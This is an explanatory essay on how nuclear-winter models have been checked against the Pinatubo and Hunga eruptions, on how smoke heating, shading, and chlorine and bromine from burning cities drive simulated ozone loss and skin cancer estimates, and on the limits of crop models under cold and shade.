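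Hansen, Sato and colleagues later checked their forecast in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (1996). They had guessed the cloud's peak optical depth, about 0.15, almost exactly. But they had wrongly assumed that its droplets would shrink to about half a micrometre within six months, as instruments at one site had recorded after El Chichón. Pinatubo's droplets instead grew for more than a year. Larger droplets trap more of the heat leaving the Earth, which offsets some of the lost sunlight, so the true peak forcing was closer to 3.5 watts per square metre than 4. The extra trapped heat also kept the stratosphere warm for much longer than the model had predicted.

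The modelled surface cooling was slightly too large, as expected if the forcing was slightly too strong. The model disagreed more with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy balance between 40° north and 40° south. From the eruption to the end of 1992, the model lost about twice as much energy there as the satellites recorded, and using improved droplet sizes in the model closed less than half of the gap. If the satellites were right, the near-match in temperature was partly luck, because a forcing that was much too strong had produced cooling only a little too large. Hansen's group did not know how accurate the satellite figures were. A different model later agreed closely with satellite measurements over a wider band of latitudes, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

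The northern winters of 1992 and 1993 were about 0.4°C warmer than in the 1992 model, with the extra warmth over Asia and North America. One proposed explanation is that the warmed stratosphere changed the winds below it, which brought mild sea air over the continents. The model had only one or two layers in the stratosphere, so it could not have simulated this realistically. El Niño or chance could also explain the warmth, because northern winters vary a great deal. If the winds were responsible, an interaction between stratospheric heating and surface weather reversed the expected cooling over large regions, even though the model forecast the global average well.

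A single success could also be luck. Hansen's group averaged the temperature record after the five eruptions since 1880 with the greatest optical depths, including Pinatubo, and found a peak cooling of 0.25 ± 0.1°C. Simpler climate models had typically predicted about 0.5°C for eruptions with peak optical depths of 0.1 to 0.15. Three of the five eruptions were near the bottom of that range, which explains part of the difference, but models of that period still seem to have overestimated the cooling somewhat.

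### Switching off the water vapour feedback

Cold air holds less water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. When a volcanic cloud cools the air, the air dries, lets more heat escape, and cools further. Neither a laboratory measurement of how water vapour absorbs heat nor a simulation with fixed humidity would show how strong this interaction between temperature and humidity is in the real atmosphere.

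Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002), used the eruption to measure how much water vapour the atmosphere loses as it cools. They ran their climate model over the five years from January 1991, three times with the observed cloud of droplets and three times without it, and took the difference as the effect of the eruption. At its driest, the simulated atmosphere had lost about 3 percent of its water vapour, as the real one did, when temperatures were about 0.5°C lower. That is a loss of about 6 percent per degree of cooling.

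They then repeated the experiment without the feedback by suppressing the effect of water vapour changes on outgoing heat, so that drying could no longer add to the cooling. This time the model cooled too little.

| June 1991 to December 1995 | Average global cooling |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.30°C |
| Observed, with El Niño effects removed | 0.33 ± 0.03°C |
| Model with water vapour feedback | 0.31°C |
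| Model without water vapour feedback | 0.19°C |

The feedback multiplied the cooling by about 1.6, so k, the fraction of each change that it fed back, was about 0.4.

Soden and colleagues pointed out that another process, such as a change in clouds, could in principle have supplied the missing 0.12°C, so they also checked the intermediate step, the drying of the upper troposphere. They used satellite measurements of heat radiation at a wavelength of 6.7 micrometres, which depends mostly on the humidity of that layer. If the layer had cooled without drying, the temperature inferred from this radiation would have fallen by about 0.8°C, more than twice the observed fall. The air therefore did dry roughly as the model predicted. In *The dust settles on water vapor feedback*, a commentary published with the study, Del Genio (2002) accepted that the model reproduced the feedback accurately.

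Soden's group already knew the outcome and used the observed volcanic cloud, so this experiment was not a forecast. Their model also held its clouds fixed, so it could not test how clouds respond to cooling. But the result depended on comparing two versions of one model, and a model is unlikely to get both the temperature and the humidity right by accident.

### A dispute over size and speed

David Douglass and Robert Knox, physicists at the University of Rochester, read the same eruption very differently. Douglass and Knox (2005), in *Climate Forcing by the Volcanic Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, described the whole climate with a single equation:

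τ × (rate of change of T) + T = λ × F

Here F is the forcing, T is the temperature change, τ is the response time, and λ is the climate sensitivity, or how far the temperature would eventually change for each watt per square metre of forcing. They fitted the equation to satellite temperatures and found a response time of about 6 months and a sensitivity of 0.18°C per watt per square metre. They calculated that a climate with no feedbacks would have a sensitivity of about 0.36, so they concluded that feedbacks halve a temperature change instead of amplifying it.

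Their case has some intuitive appeal. Dividing the unsmoothed temperature drop of about 0.7°C by the peak forcing of about 3.4 watts per square metre gives a ratio of 0.2, without any elaborate model. The cooling also peaked only about seven months after the cloud did. They argued that other scientists had missed this by assuming that the climate responds slowly.

The first published version put the sensitivity at 0.15, equivalent to about 0.6°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, compared with the conventional figure of about 3°C. Wigley, Ammann and colleagues (2005), in *Comment on “Climate forcing by the volcanic eruption of Mount Pinatubo”*, tested the method on a climate model with a known sensitivity of 0.46. The method fitted the model's temperature curve well but returned a sensitivity of 0.166, just over a third of the true value.

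The error came from the ocean. When the surface cools, water below the top layer supplies heat that holds the temperature up, and the single equation leaves this out. At the moment of greatest cooling the temperature is briefly steady, so

sensitivity = cooling ÷ (forcing − heat supplied from below).

Wigley and colleagues put the cooling at 0.5°C and the forcing at the time at 2.6 watts per square metre. If the ocean is ignored, these figures give a climate sensitivity of 0.19°C per watt per square metre, close to Douglass and Knox's value. If the ocean supplied 2 watts per square metre, the sensitivity was 0.83. Robock (2005), in *Comment on “Climate forcing by the volcanic eruption of Mount Pinatubo”*, also attributed the low value to neglect of the deep ocean. He noted that such a low sensitivity would mean that a brief forcing had produced as much cooling as a permanent one would, whereas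 he expected it to produce about 30 percent as much. Douglass and Knox replied to both comments, and their numbers changed only slightly in a revised edition.

The test on a known model is convincing, because a method that fails there can't be trusted where the answer is unknown. But the ocean's contribution of 2 watts per square metre was estimated from simulations, since the measurements were too sparse. A contribution of 1.5 would have given a sensitivity of 0.45, and 2.2 would have given 1.25. Pinatubo is therefore a poor way to measure long-term sensitivity. Robock cites calculations by Wigley's group in which peak cooling rises only with the 0.2 power of sensitivity. Doubling the sensitivity then increases peak cooling by just 15 percent, and a 10 percent error in peak cooling would change the inferred sensitivity by about 60 percent.

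If the smoke from a nuclear war cleared within a year or two, modellers could predict the peak cooling fairly well without knowing the climate sensitivity precisely. The sensitivity would matter more if soot stayed in the atmosphere for most of a decade, because the ocean would have time to lose much more of its heat.

### From Pinatubo to a nuclear winter

The eruption exercised several links in the middle of the chain and none at either end.

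| Link | How far Pinatubo tested it |
|---|---|
| Fire and soot production | Not at all |
| Self-lofting | Not at all, because the eruption itself lifted the gas and the droplets absorb little sunlight |
| Spread and removal of particles | In a stratosphere only a few degrees warmer than usual |
| Dimming | Up to an optical depth of about 0.15 |
| Surface cooling | Up to about 0.5°C |
| Water vapour feedback | For a drying of about 3 percent |
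| Famine | Not at all |

Pinatubo's droplets also dimmed sunlight differently than soot would. Dutton and Christy (1992), in *Solar radiative forcing at selected locations and evidence for global lower tropospheric cooling*, reported that direct sunlight fell by as much as 25 to 30 percent at four remote sites. The total loss of radiation was far smaller, up to 5 percent at first according to *FIRE and MUD*, a US Geological Survey volume on the eruption. This was because the droplets scattered most of the missing direct light onward to the ground. Soot would absorb that light and heat the stratosphere.

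According to the National Academies committee, volcanic particles typically stay in the stratosphere for one to several years. The committee also notes that a climate model used in several nuclear war studies moves air through many parts of the stratosphere faster than observations imply, so if anything the model should remove smoke too soon. This is reassuring about the ordinary circulation, but it is little evidence of how the model performs once smoke has altered the circulation.

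In the soot calculations for the two standard wars, 5 Tg of soot absorbs 7 percent of sunlight and 150 Tg absorbs 89 percent. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight on average, so these percentages imply losses of about 17 and 210 watts per square metre, or roughly 5 and 60 times Pinatubo's peak forcing. These estimates are crude because the percentages assume an overhead sun and the losses ignore the heat that the hot smoke would radiate back down.

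If cooling grew in proportion to Pinatubo's half a degree, 5 Tg would cool the planet by about 2.4°C, not far above the 1.25°C simulated by Robock's group and the 2°C simulated at Los Alamos. The same rule gives 30°C for 150 Tg, which is several times the global cooling of the last ice age and not credible. This scaling leaves out the heat from the smoke, any change in how the oceans, clouds and ice respond, and how long the volcanic and smoke clouds last.

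The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which produced a cloud several times as opaque as Pinatubo's, offers only limited help. In *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation*, Hansen's group cites an average cooling of about 0.5°C at some 50 northern weather stations, not much more than their normal variation from year to year. Killing frosts struck the north-eastern United States in June, July and August 1816, but some other regions hardly cooled, or even warmed. This evidence suggests that a much thicker cloud did not cause much more cooling, but fifty stations are too few to establish that, and they don't cover most of the ocean.

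Some of the physics probably applies to larger forcings better than the temperatures do. At 6 percent per degree, a cooling of 10°C would remove nearly half of the atmosphere's water vapour, far more than the 3 percent lost after Pinatubo. But the atmosphere already contains very cold air near the poles and at high altitude, and scientists know how much vapour such air can hold. They have much less evidence about how clouds would behave under a stratosphere darkened by soot, and Soden's experiment did not test clouds.

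A failed Pinatubo forecast would have been strong evidence against nuclear winter. If a model couldn't predict half a degree of cooling from a well-measured cloud, there would be little reason to trust its prediction of ten degrees from a hypothetical one. The forecast's success is good evidence that a long-lasting layer of particles would cool the surface, and reasonable evidence for the approximate amount of cooling once 5 Tg of soot is in place. For 150 Tg, it supports the direction of the change much more strongly than the amount.

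### Hunga's water

On 15 January 2022 the Hunga volcano, which lies under shallow water in Tonga in the South Pacific, produced the most explosive eruption of the satellite era. It blasted seawater into the stratosphere and increased the water vapour there by about 10 percent. Going by Pinatubo, one might have expected marked cooling, but neither Pinatubo nor any other eruption in the satellite record had added a comparable amount of water.

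Water vapour in the stratosphere traps heat, so some scientists expected Hunga to warm the surface, whereas Pinatubo had cooled it. In 2023 Stuart Jenkins and colleagues estimated that the warming would be slight. When 2023 and 2024 set global temperature records, the volcano looked like a plausible contributor.

Other groups calculated that the sulfate droplets mattered more than the water. Hunga released about as much sulfur as Pinatubo, but 95 percent of it returned to the Earth's surface because the vent was underwater, according to Graham Mann, a volcanic aerosol specialist quoted in MessageToEagle's *Atmospheric Impact Of Hunga Eruption*. The sulfur that remained seems to have had an unusually strong effect for its mass. In the moist cloud, droplets grew large enough to scatter sunlight efficiently within a couple of weeks, compared with about four months after Pinatubo. The water therefore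 helped the sulfate reflect sunlight, even though it also trapped heat directly. Adding the usual effect of a little sulfate to the effect of the extra water would have missed that interaction.

*The Hunga Volcanic Eruption Atmospheric Impacts Report* (2025), from the World Climate Research Programme's APARC project, is the latest international assessment and draws on the work of 159 scientists and more than ten climate models. NOAA's *International Report Unveils the Global Atmospheric Impacts of the 2022 Hunga Volcano Eruption* (2025) summarizes its main results. In the models, the eruption cooled the surface by about 0.05°C, a tenth of Pinatubo's effect and too little to distinguish from natural variability. The eruption did not cause the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024. The middle and upper stratosphere cooled by 0.5 to 1°C, whereas earlier eruptions had warmed the stratosphere.

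The claim that Hunga caused the record heat was still circulating after the assessment. In November 2026, *Hat der Vulkan Hunga Tonga die Rekordwärme verursacht?*, a German fact-check by Faktenfackel, rebutted it and described the surface effect as small and of uncertain sign. That is slightly more cautious than the assessment, but reasonable, because when a warming and a cooling effect nearly cancel, a modest error in either can change the sign of the net effect.

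The Hunga eruption was consistent with the physics that Pinatubo had tested. Sulfate still reflected sunlight and water vapour still trapped heat, and modellers could simulate the outcome once they had measurements of both. It would have been a mistake to describe the eruption by its explosive power alone, which worked tolerably well only for comparing large eruptions on land. Satellites and balloons detected the water quickly, before anyone had to rely on a forecast that omitted it.

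The plume from a burning city would also be a mixture, containing water vapour from the fire and the surrounding air, organic matter, and other material from the buildings. Some of these ingredients could change how particles grow, how long they last and, through chemistry on their surfaces, how much ozone survives. Simulations that begin with pure black carbon in the upper atmosphere leave out most of this mixture, and modellers cannot learn from eruptions which of the missing ingredients would matter.

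## Ozone loss: an effect that appeared only when smoke, heat and chemistry were combined

Ozone (O₃) is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise burn skin and damage DNA. Scientists measure the amount overhead in Dobson units. A typical column is about 300 units, which would form a layer 3 millimetres thick if it were pure gas at ground level.

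In the early 1980s, researchers mostly studied nuclear war's effect on ozone separately from smoke's effect on climate. Combining the two in one model changed both the size of the expected ozone loss and its main cause.

### Fireballs without smoke

A nuclear fireball heats the air so much that some of its nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide, NO. The usual estimate is about 5,000 tonnes of it per megaton of explosive yield. Nitric oxide destroys ozone in two steps:

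NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The single oxygen atom, O, comes from sunlight splitting ozone. Overall, one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom become two ordinary oxygen molecules. The nitric oxide comes out unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle many times.

In 1985 the National Research Council calculated how much ozone these nitrogen oxides would destroy after a war of 6,500 megatons. *Massive global ozone loss predicted following regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2008) reports the result as a peak loss of 17 percent after one year, averaged over the Northern Hemisphere, while the National Academies committee describes the same figure as a global average. Half of that loss remained by the third year. The calculation treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column in which gases mixed slowly upwards, and it left out smoke.

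If nitrogen oxides from fireballs were the only cause of ozone loss, smaller weapons would destroy very little ozone. According to a 2021 study by Bardeen, Kinnison and colleagues, *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, only weapons above about 800 kilotons have fireballs energetic enough to put nitrogen oxides directly into the stratosphere. A hundred 15-kiloton bombs would produce about 7,500 tonnes of nitric oxide, but their fireballs would leave it too low in the atmosphere to matter. Someone using the 1985 method would therefore have expected almost no ozone loss from a war between India and Pakistan.

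In 1990 Kao and colleagues put smoke and nitrogen oxides from the same 6,500-megaton war into a three-dimensional model. The smoke warmed large parts of the stratosphere by more than 50°C, and as much as 15 percent of the ozone column disappeared in 20 days. They lacked the computing power to continue. Some of the loss in those 20 days came from rising smoke pushing ozone aside, so the run could not show how much ozone the heat would destroy over several years.

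### Why heat destroys ozone

Mills and colleagues simulated the ten years after a much smaller war. They put 5 Tg of soot over Pakistan in a model with detailed stratospheric chemistry and left out the nitrogen oxides from the explosions. They also ran the model with the same soot but prevented it from heating the air, so the difference between the runs showed the effect of the heating.

With the heating, the world lost 20 to 25 percent of its ozone for five years. The loss was 25 to 45 percent at middle latitudes and 50 to 70 percent at high northern latitudes. The weapons in this war totaled 1.5 megatons, less than a four-thousandth of the yield in the 1985 calculation, but they caused a larger and longer ozone loss.

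Heat matters because molecules usually need a minimum energy to react when they collide. The rate constant k, which sets the speed of a reaction for given amounts of the ingredients, follows

k = A × e^(−B/T)

where T is the temperature in kelvin, and A and B are constants that chemists measure in the laboratory. For the direct reaction O + O₃ → 2O₂, B is about 2,060 kelvin. Warming the air from 220 to 265 kelvin, a rise of 45°C, therefore makes this reaction nearly five times as fast. In the simulation the stratosphere was 30 to 60°C warmer than normal throughout the first year. At the heights with the most ozone, k rose by a factor of 3 to 6 for the direct reaction and by 2 to 4 for the first step of the nitrogen cycle.

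A simple balance gives a rough idea of what this does to ozone. Sunlight makes ozone at some rate P. The direct reaction destroys it at a rate proportional to k times the square of the ozone concentration, because the supply of single oxygen atoms is itself proportional to ozone. When the two rates balance,

ozone = √(P / ck)

where c is a constant. If k quadruples, ozone falls by half.

Ozone in the whole column falls by less than that, partly because winds control the amount lower down more than local chemistry does. Thinner ozone also lets more ultraviolet light reach lower levels, where it splits ordinary oxygen and makes new ozone, which partly offsets the loss. In the simulation, the extra light raised the global rate of oxygen splitting by about 60 percent in the first year.

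The direct reaction slowed within a year as the ozone was depleted, but the nitrogen cycle stayed fast for years. The nitrogen oxides came not from the bombs but from nitrous oxide (N₂O), which rises from below and forms them naturally in the stratosphere. Smoke made these gases more destructive. Its plume carried up extra nitrous oxide, and the stratospheric circulation then slowed to less than half its normal speed, so the nitrogen oxides stayed longer.

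The heat also had one protective effect. The warmed stratosphere prevented the reactions in very cold clouds that the Antarctic ozone hole depends on, so the hole did not form for two years.

*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with a full ocean and sea ice. Global ozone loss was again 20 to 25 percent, from the second year to the fifth, and was still 8 percent after ten years. Mills and colleagues also found that heating near the bottom of the stratosphere let in up to 4.3 times as much water vapour, which sunlight breaks into further ozone-destroying compounds.

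They calculated how the loss would affect the UV index, a scale of how quickly sunlight damages skin, on which 11 or higher is extreme. In June the index reached 12 to 21 over the most populous parts of North America and southern Europe. Someone who burns in 10 minutes at an index of 10 would burn in about 6 minutes at an index of 16.

### Shade changes the chemistry of a larger war

Both simulations included soot's absorption of sunlight when calculating heating, but not when calculating the light that drives chemical reactions. Bardeen and colleagues corrected this and simulated wars that produced 5 and 150 Tg of soot. They repeated the simulations without letting soot block the light that drives reactions, or without the nitric oxide from fireballs and fires.

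With 5 Tg of smoke, global ozone loss peaked at about 25 percent after two to three years, and recovery took 12 years. Neither switch changed these results much. With 150 Tg, the loss reached 75 percent globally and 65 percent in the tropics, and the depletion lasted 15 years.

In the larger war, when shading was left out, heat made the reactions that create and destroy ozone run almost three times as fast as normal. Including shading cut them to less than a quarter of their normal speed, because the smoke blocked the light that drives them. This slowed the production of new ozone so much that shading increased the global loss by 15 percent. The nitric oxide, the only cause in the 1985 calculation, added about 5 percent for the first few years.

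A modeller could therefore have studied the 5 Tg case carefully and still got the chemistry of the 150 Tg case wrong. In the smaller war, shading reduced the ozone loss only slightly, if at all, so someone testing one factor at a time would reasonably have dropped shading from the model.

Ozone loss after the 5 Tg war raised UV-B at the ground, the band of ultraviolet light that causes most sunburn, by up to 10 percent on average. After the 150 Tg war, UV-B at first fell sharply because the soot absorbed more than the missing ozone would have. The soot cleared before the ozone recovered, so after about seven years UV-B rose above normal, by up to 20 percent. The UV index, which gives more weight to the wavelengths that ozone absorbs best, exceeded 35 in the tropics for four years. Crops and plankton would face this extra ultraviolet light just as sunlight was returning.

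### Chlorine on Australian smoke

All these simulations included the heating and shading caused by smoke, but none included chemical reactions on the smoke itself. Mills and colleagues had noted this gap in 2008, but they were thinking mainly of soot destroying ozone directly. Laboratory estimates of how often a collision between ozone and soot destroys the ozone ranged from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million.

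The reaction that turned out to matter involves chlorine. Most of the chlorine that CFCs (the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) have left in the lower stratosphere is in hydrogen chloride, HCl, and chlorine nitrate, ClONO₂. Neither attacks ozone, but they can react with each other in or on particles:

ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Sunlight then splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle much like that of nitric oxide. Hydrogen chloride has to dissolve in the particles for this to happen quickly. It dissolves readily in the stratosphere's usual droplets of sulfuric acid and water only below about −78°C, which is one reason the ozone hole forms over Antarctica.

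After the Australian fires of 2019–2020, satellites recorded a large drop in hydrogen chloride over southern middle latitudes, in air that would normally be much too warm for such a drop. In *Chlorine activation and enhanced ozone depletion induced by wildfire aerosol*, Solomon, Stone and colleagues (2023) proposed that the hydrogen chloride had dissolved in the smoke. Aged smoke probably contains a lot of organic acids, and hydrogen chloride can dissolve in these even in air this warm.

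They tested the idea by running one model four ways. One run had no chemistry on organic smoke. Another included only a nitrogen reaction that extra particle surface speeds up. A third treated the organic matter as if it were water diluting the sulfuric acid, and the last used the measured solubility of hydrogen chloride in hexanoic acid. Only the last run matched the satellite records of ozone, hydrogen chloride, chlorine nitrate and chlorine monoxide reasonably well through the year. The third run produced far too much chlorine monoxide at first and destroyed too much ozone.

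This is strong evidence, because calculations using a solubility measured decades earlier for other purposes matched observations of several gases at once. It is less direct than a laboratory test on real smoke. Hexanoic acid was the only organic acid with published measurements below −53°C, and Solomon and colleagues had to assume that the smoke particles behaved like liquids.

The new chemistry removed 3 to 5 percent of the ozone column at southern middle latitudes, about three times as much as the nitrogen reaction alone. In a separate analysis of satellite data, *Australian wildfires cause the largest stratospheric warming since Pinatubo* reported an observed loss of 12 Dobson units between 13 and 22 kilometres, compared with 7 in earlier simulations.

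The National Academies committee scaled up the Australian result and considered an ozone loss of 10 to 25 percent at middle latitudes plausible for 5 Tg of smoke. This is a useful rough check, but smoke from a war might rise much higher, and the height can reverse the effect. *Smoke-charged vortex doubles hemispheric aerosol in the middle stratosphere*, a 2024 study of the same fires, explains that reactions on smoke remove nitrogen oxides and release chlorine. These reactions reduce ozone in the lower stratosphere, where chlorine and related chemicals cause most of the ozone destruction, but increase it higher up, where nitrogen oxides cause much of the destruction. Only about 3 percent as much smoke reached the middle stratosphere as the lower, but each particle there had a much larger effect.

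### Cities full of plastic

The Australian smoke released chlorine that was already in the stratosphere. A burning city would add more from PVC pipes, cables and window frames, along with bromine from flame retardants. Yook and Solomon (2025) added this chlorine and bromine to the simulated 5 Tg war in *Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic*, a conference presentation of work published the same year in *Earth's Future*.

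They multiplied 250 Tg of burning fuel by measured emissions per kilogram, which gave roughly 3 Tg of chlorine and 0.08 Tg of bromine, along with 5 Tg of black carbon, 1.6 Tg of organic carbon and 0.5 Tg of nitric oxide. By a rough calculation, the stratosphere now holds about 3 Tg of chlorine in all its forms. They also added the new chemistry of hydrogen chloride on organic smoke to the model, then ran it with and without the gases.

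| Run | Smoke | Chlorine | Bromine | Nitric oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | No | No |
| Smoke only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Smoke and chlorine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Smoke and bromine | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Smoke and nitric oxide | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With all the processes included, the simulated world lost about 40 percent of its ozone within the first year. Without the chlorine and bromine, the loss was similar to Bardeen's, so these two gases account for most of the increase over his result. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published version as having losses above 80 percent over the Arctic and about 50 percent over northern middle latitudes. *Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection from a Regional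 Nuclear Conflict* (Yook, Solomon and Stone, 2026) calls the result an Arctic ozone hole.

If the extra loss with all three gases differs from the sum of the extra losses with each gas alone, the gases must interact. Identifying which pair is responsible would also require runs with each of the three possible pairs.

Yook and Solomon also compared runs with the new smoke chemistry on and off. The nitrogen cycle destroyed more ozone after the war than before it when the new chemistry was off, but less when it was on. Mills and Bardeen had both named the nitrogen cycle as a main cause of the ozone loss from 5 Tg of smoke, which was correct for smoke without surface reactions.

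The 40 percent figure depends heavily on how much chlorine reaches the stratosphere. The simulation released almost all the fires' estimated chlorine at about 9 to 13 kilometres, but hydrogen chloride dissolves easily in water, so rain in the fire's own cloud might remove much of it before it gets that high. The estimate of how much chlorine the fires release could also be too low, because it uses Toon's figure of 20 grams of black carbon per kilogram of fuel. At the National Academies' figure of 7.7 grams for buildings, producing 5 Tg of black carbon would take about 650 Tg of fuel and release more than twice as much chlorine.

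### Three estimates for the same soot

A third group, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), found a much smaller loss in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*. In their simulations, 5 Tg of black carbon from a war between India and Pakistan removed a little over 400 Tg of ozone, or about 12 percent. Adding organic matter to the smoke increased the loss. All the groups in the table used some version of the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model (WACCM), from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research.

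| Study | Model version | What the simulation added to heating by soot | Global ozone loss for 5 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues, 2008 | WACCM3 | Nothing | 20–25% |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | WACCM4 | Full ocean and sea ice | 20–25% |
| Bardeen and colleagues | WACCM4 | Shading of the chemistry, nitric oxide | 25% |
| Yook and Solomon | WACCM4 | Chlorine, bromine, nitric oxide, reactions on organic smoke | 40% |
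| Zhuo and colleagues | WACCM6 | Organic matter in some runs | 12% |

The halogens (chlorine and bromine) probably explain most of the gap between 25 and 40 percent, since removing them nearly closes it. The gap between 12 and 25 percent is harder to explain. The stratosphere in Zhuo's simulation also warmed by more than 50°C, so weak heating is not an obvious explanation. Shorter-lived soot probably isn't enough either. In Bardeen's simulation, soot particles clumped together and fell out sooner than in the 2014 simulation, which sped up the recovery but barely changed the peak loss. The newer model may treat particles or chemistry differently, or the 12 percent may be an average over a longer period rather than a peak. Running the old and new versions with identical smoke would help to separate these possibilities.

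Zhuo and colleagues also found that the 5 Tg war damaged ozone about as much as a 16 Tg war between the United States and Russia. Smoke released nearer the equator probably gets more sunlight to lift it and enters the part of the stratosphere where air rises. The mass of soot alone is therefore not enough information to pass from the fire link to the ozone link.

### Deaths from skin cancer

Xu and colleagues used the Bardeen and Yook simulations to estimate deaths from skin cancer. Their basic formula is

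relative change in deaths = C × relative change in ultraviolet dose

where C is a measured constant for each type of cancer. They then adjusted for age and skin colour. They used the population of the year 2000, assumed that people would not change how they behave outdoors, and in their main estimates left out deaths from the war itself and from famine.

| Simulation | Change in skin cancer deaths by the end of the simulation | Change over a century |
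|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg, Bardeen | 5,300 more in 15 years | 21,200 more |
| 5 Tg, Yook | 9,800 more in 10 years | 75,000 more |
| 150 Tg, Bardeen | 8,500 fewer in 15 years | 15,800 fewer |

The larger war leads to fewer skin cancer deaths because the years of reduced ultraviolet light under the smoke outweigh the years of increased ultraviolet light that follow. When Xu and colleagues accounted for starvation, the largest reduction in deaths shrank from about 17,000 to 1,100, since most of the people who might have avoided skin cancer would already be dead. Even 75,000 deaths over a century is about as many as skin cancer caused worldwide in 2000. The effect of ultraviolet light on food could well matter more than its effect on skin.

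The two 5 Tg estimates differ partly because their baselines differ. Average UV-B at the ground peaked at about 0.68 watts per square metre in both simulations, but without a war it was 0.48 to 0.56 in Bardeen's model and only 0.40 to 0.48 in Yook's. The same peak was therefore a rise of about 20 percent in Bardeen's model and up to 55 percent in Yook's. (The 20 percent is about twice the increase that Bardeen's group had reported.) Because the formula uses relative changes, a baseline that is too low would inflate the number of deaths. Scientists should be able to settle this part of the disagreement by measuring today's ultraviolet light.

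### Could better component tests have found this?

Researchers in the 1980s could probably have found the effect of heat on ozone by testing the ozone link alone. Chemists had already measured how temperature changes the important reactions, and Bardeen and colleagues note that Turco's group recognised in 1983 that hot smoke could alter their speed. An ozone modeller in 1985 could have raised the temperature of the stratosphere by 50°C and rerun the one-dimensional model. This component test, with one new input, should have shown a large loss even for a war with small weapons. It would have missed the slower circulation and the extra nitrous oxide, which appear only when chemistry and winds are modelled together. Still, the basic failure was that the people testing the ozone link did not include the heating that the smoke link would supply.

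Finding the chlorine reaction would have taken more luck. The solubility measurements that Solomon's group used date from the 1950s to 1990, and were of interest partly for making plastics and synthetic rubber. Any laboratory could have exposed cold organic acids to hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. But nuclear war modellers usually assumed that the smoke was pure black carbon, so their calculations gave no reason to test organic acids. Discovering the reaction took a real fire, with its full mixture of ingredients, and satellites that happened to be measuring the right gases.

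Component tests are much more useful now that chemists know about the reaction. Solomon and colleagues and the National Academies committee both call for laboratory work on smoke chemistry, and experimenters could measure these reactions on real smoke at stratospheric temperatures. The chlorine from plastics needs a different test, because forest fires contain too little of it to show what the chlorine from a burning city would do. Experimenters could burn PVC with wood beneath a cloud of water droplets and measure how much hydrogen chloride gets through. If the droplets caught nearly all of it, the estimated ozone loss for 5 Tg would fall back towards 25 percent.

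## Crop and food models pushed beyond the conditions they were fitted to

Most deaths in a nuclear winter would probably be from hunger. To estimate how many, researchers put the simulated weather into a crop model and then make assumptions about how people would store, trade and replace food. Crop models reproduce present-day harvests fairly well, but even a small nuclear war would take them outside the conditions they were fitted to.

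### From daily weather to a harvest

A process-based crop model simulates a plant one day at a time and uses accumulated warmth to track its development. Each day, the model takes the number of degrees by which the average temperature exceeds a base, which is 8°C for maize in most models, and adds it to a running total. The crop ripens when the total reaches a set amount.

Suppose a maize variety needs 1,200 of these degree-days. At an average of 18°C, it collects 10 a day and ripens in 120 days. If the season is 2°C cooler, the maize needs 150 days, and if it is 4°C cooler, the maize needs 200. A farmer with 160 frost-free days would still get a ripe crop after 2°C of cooling but not after 4°C.

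Growth depends mainly on light:

daily growth = light caught by the leaves × efficiency × stress factor

The efficiency is the mass of plant produced per unit of light. The stress factor is 1 in ideal conditions and falls towards 0 when the plant is too cold, too dry or short of nitrogen. The model works out how dry the plant is by adding rain to the soil each day and subtracting what evaporates or passes through the leaves. The yield is a certain share of the plant's final mass.

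Modellers also have to decide how stresses combine. If cold alone cuts growth to 80 percent and drought alone cuts it to 70, a model that multiplies them gives 56 percent, while one that counts only the worst stress gives 70. The widely used EPIC family of models counts only the worst stress on any given day, so a milder cold stress adds nothing to the harm from drought.

Modellers set many of the parameters in these models using data from existing farms. They choose the degree-day total so that simulated crops ripen when real ones do, and some adjust their models until simulated yields match national statistics. The models are therefore calibrated to roughly the weather and farming of the past few decades.

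### Cold, shade and missing fertiliser

*A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues, 2020) used six crop models to simulate the standard 5 Tg war scenario. The models treated cold very differently.

| Model | What cold does to the crop |
|---|---|
| EPIC-BOKU, GEPIC, PEPIC | Winter crops lose mass, depending on snow cover and the crop's sensitivity to frost |
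| LPJmL | Crops ripen more slowly, and harvest comes after 240 days at the latest for maize |
| pDSSAT | Maize leaves suffer below 6°C, and wheat that has adjusted to cold dies below −25°C |
| PROMET | Crops other than winter wheat die below −8°C |

A few hours at about −2°C can kill a maize plant, so some of these thresholds look too lenient. Jägermeyr and colleagues note that these models reliably reproduce harvest losses from extreme heat, but the team knew of no similar global check for cold. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) has a project to add cold damage, waterlogging and floods to three crop models. PIK reasons that the models probably underestimate the harm from a nuclear winter because modellers built them to study warming.

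Shade is also difficult to model because its effect depends on how much of the remaining light is scattered. Leaves deep in a crop get little direct sun, so a field uses scattered light more efficiently than direct light. Smoke that scatters some of the sunlight could therefore do less harm than the total loss of light suggests. Jägermeyr's group considered the size of this effect unresolved and left it out.

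They also left out ultraviolet light, which would increase as the ozone thinned, because there was no model of how it affects cereal yields. And they assumed that farmers would have as much fertiliser, fuel, seed and labour as before the war. That could be badly wrong even in countries far from the fighting, since many of them import fuel and fertiliser.

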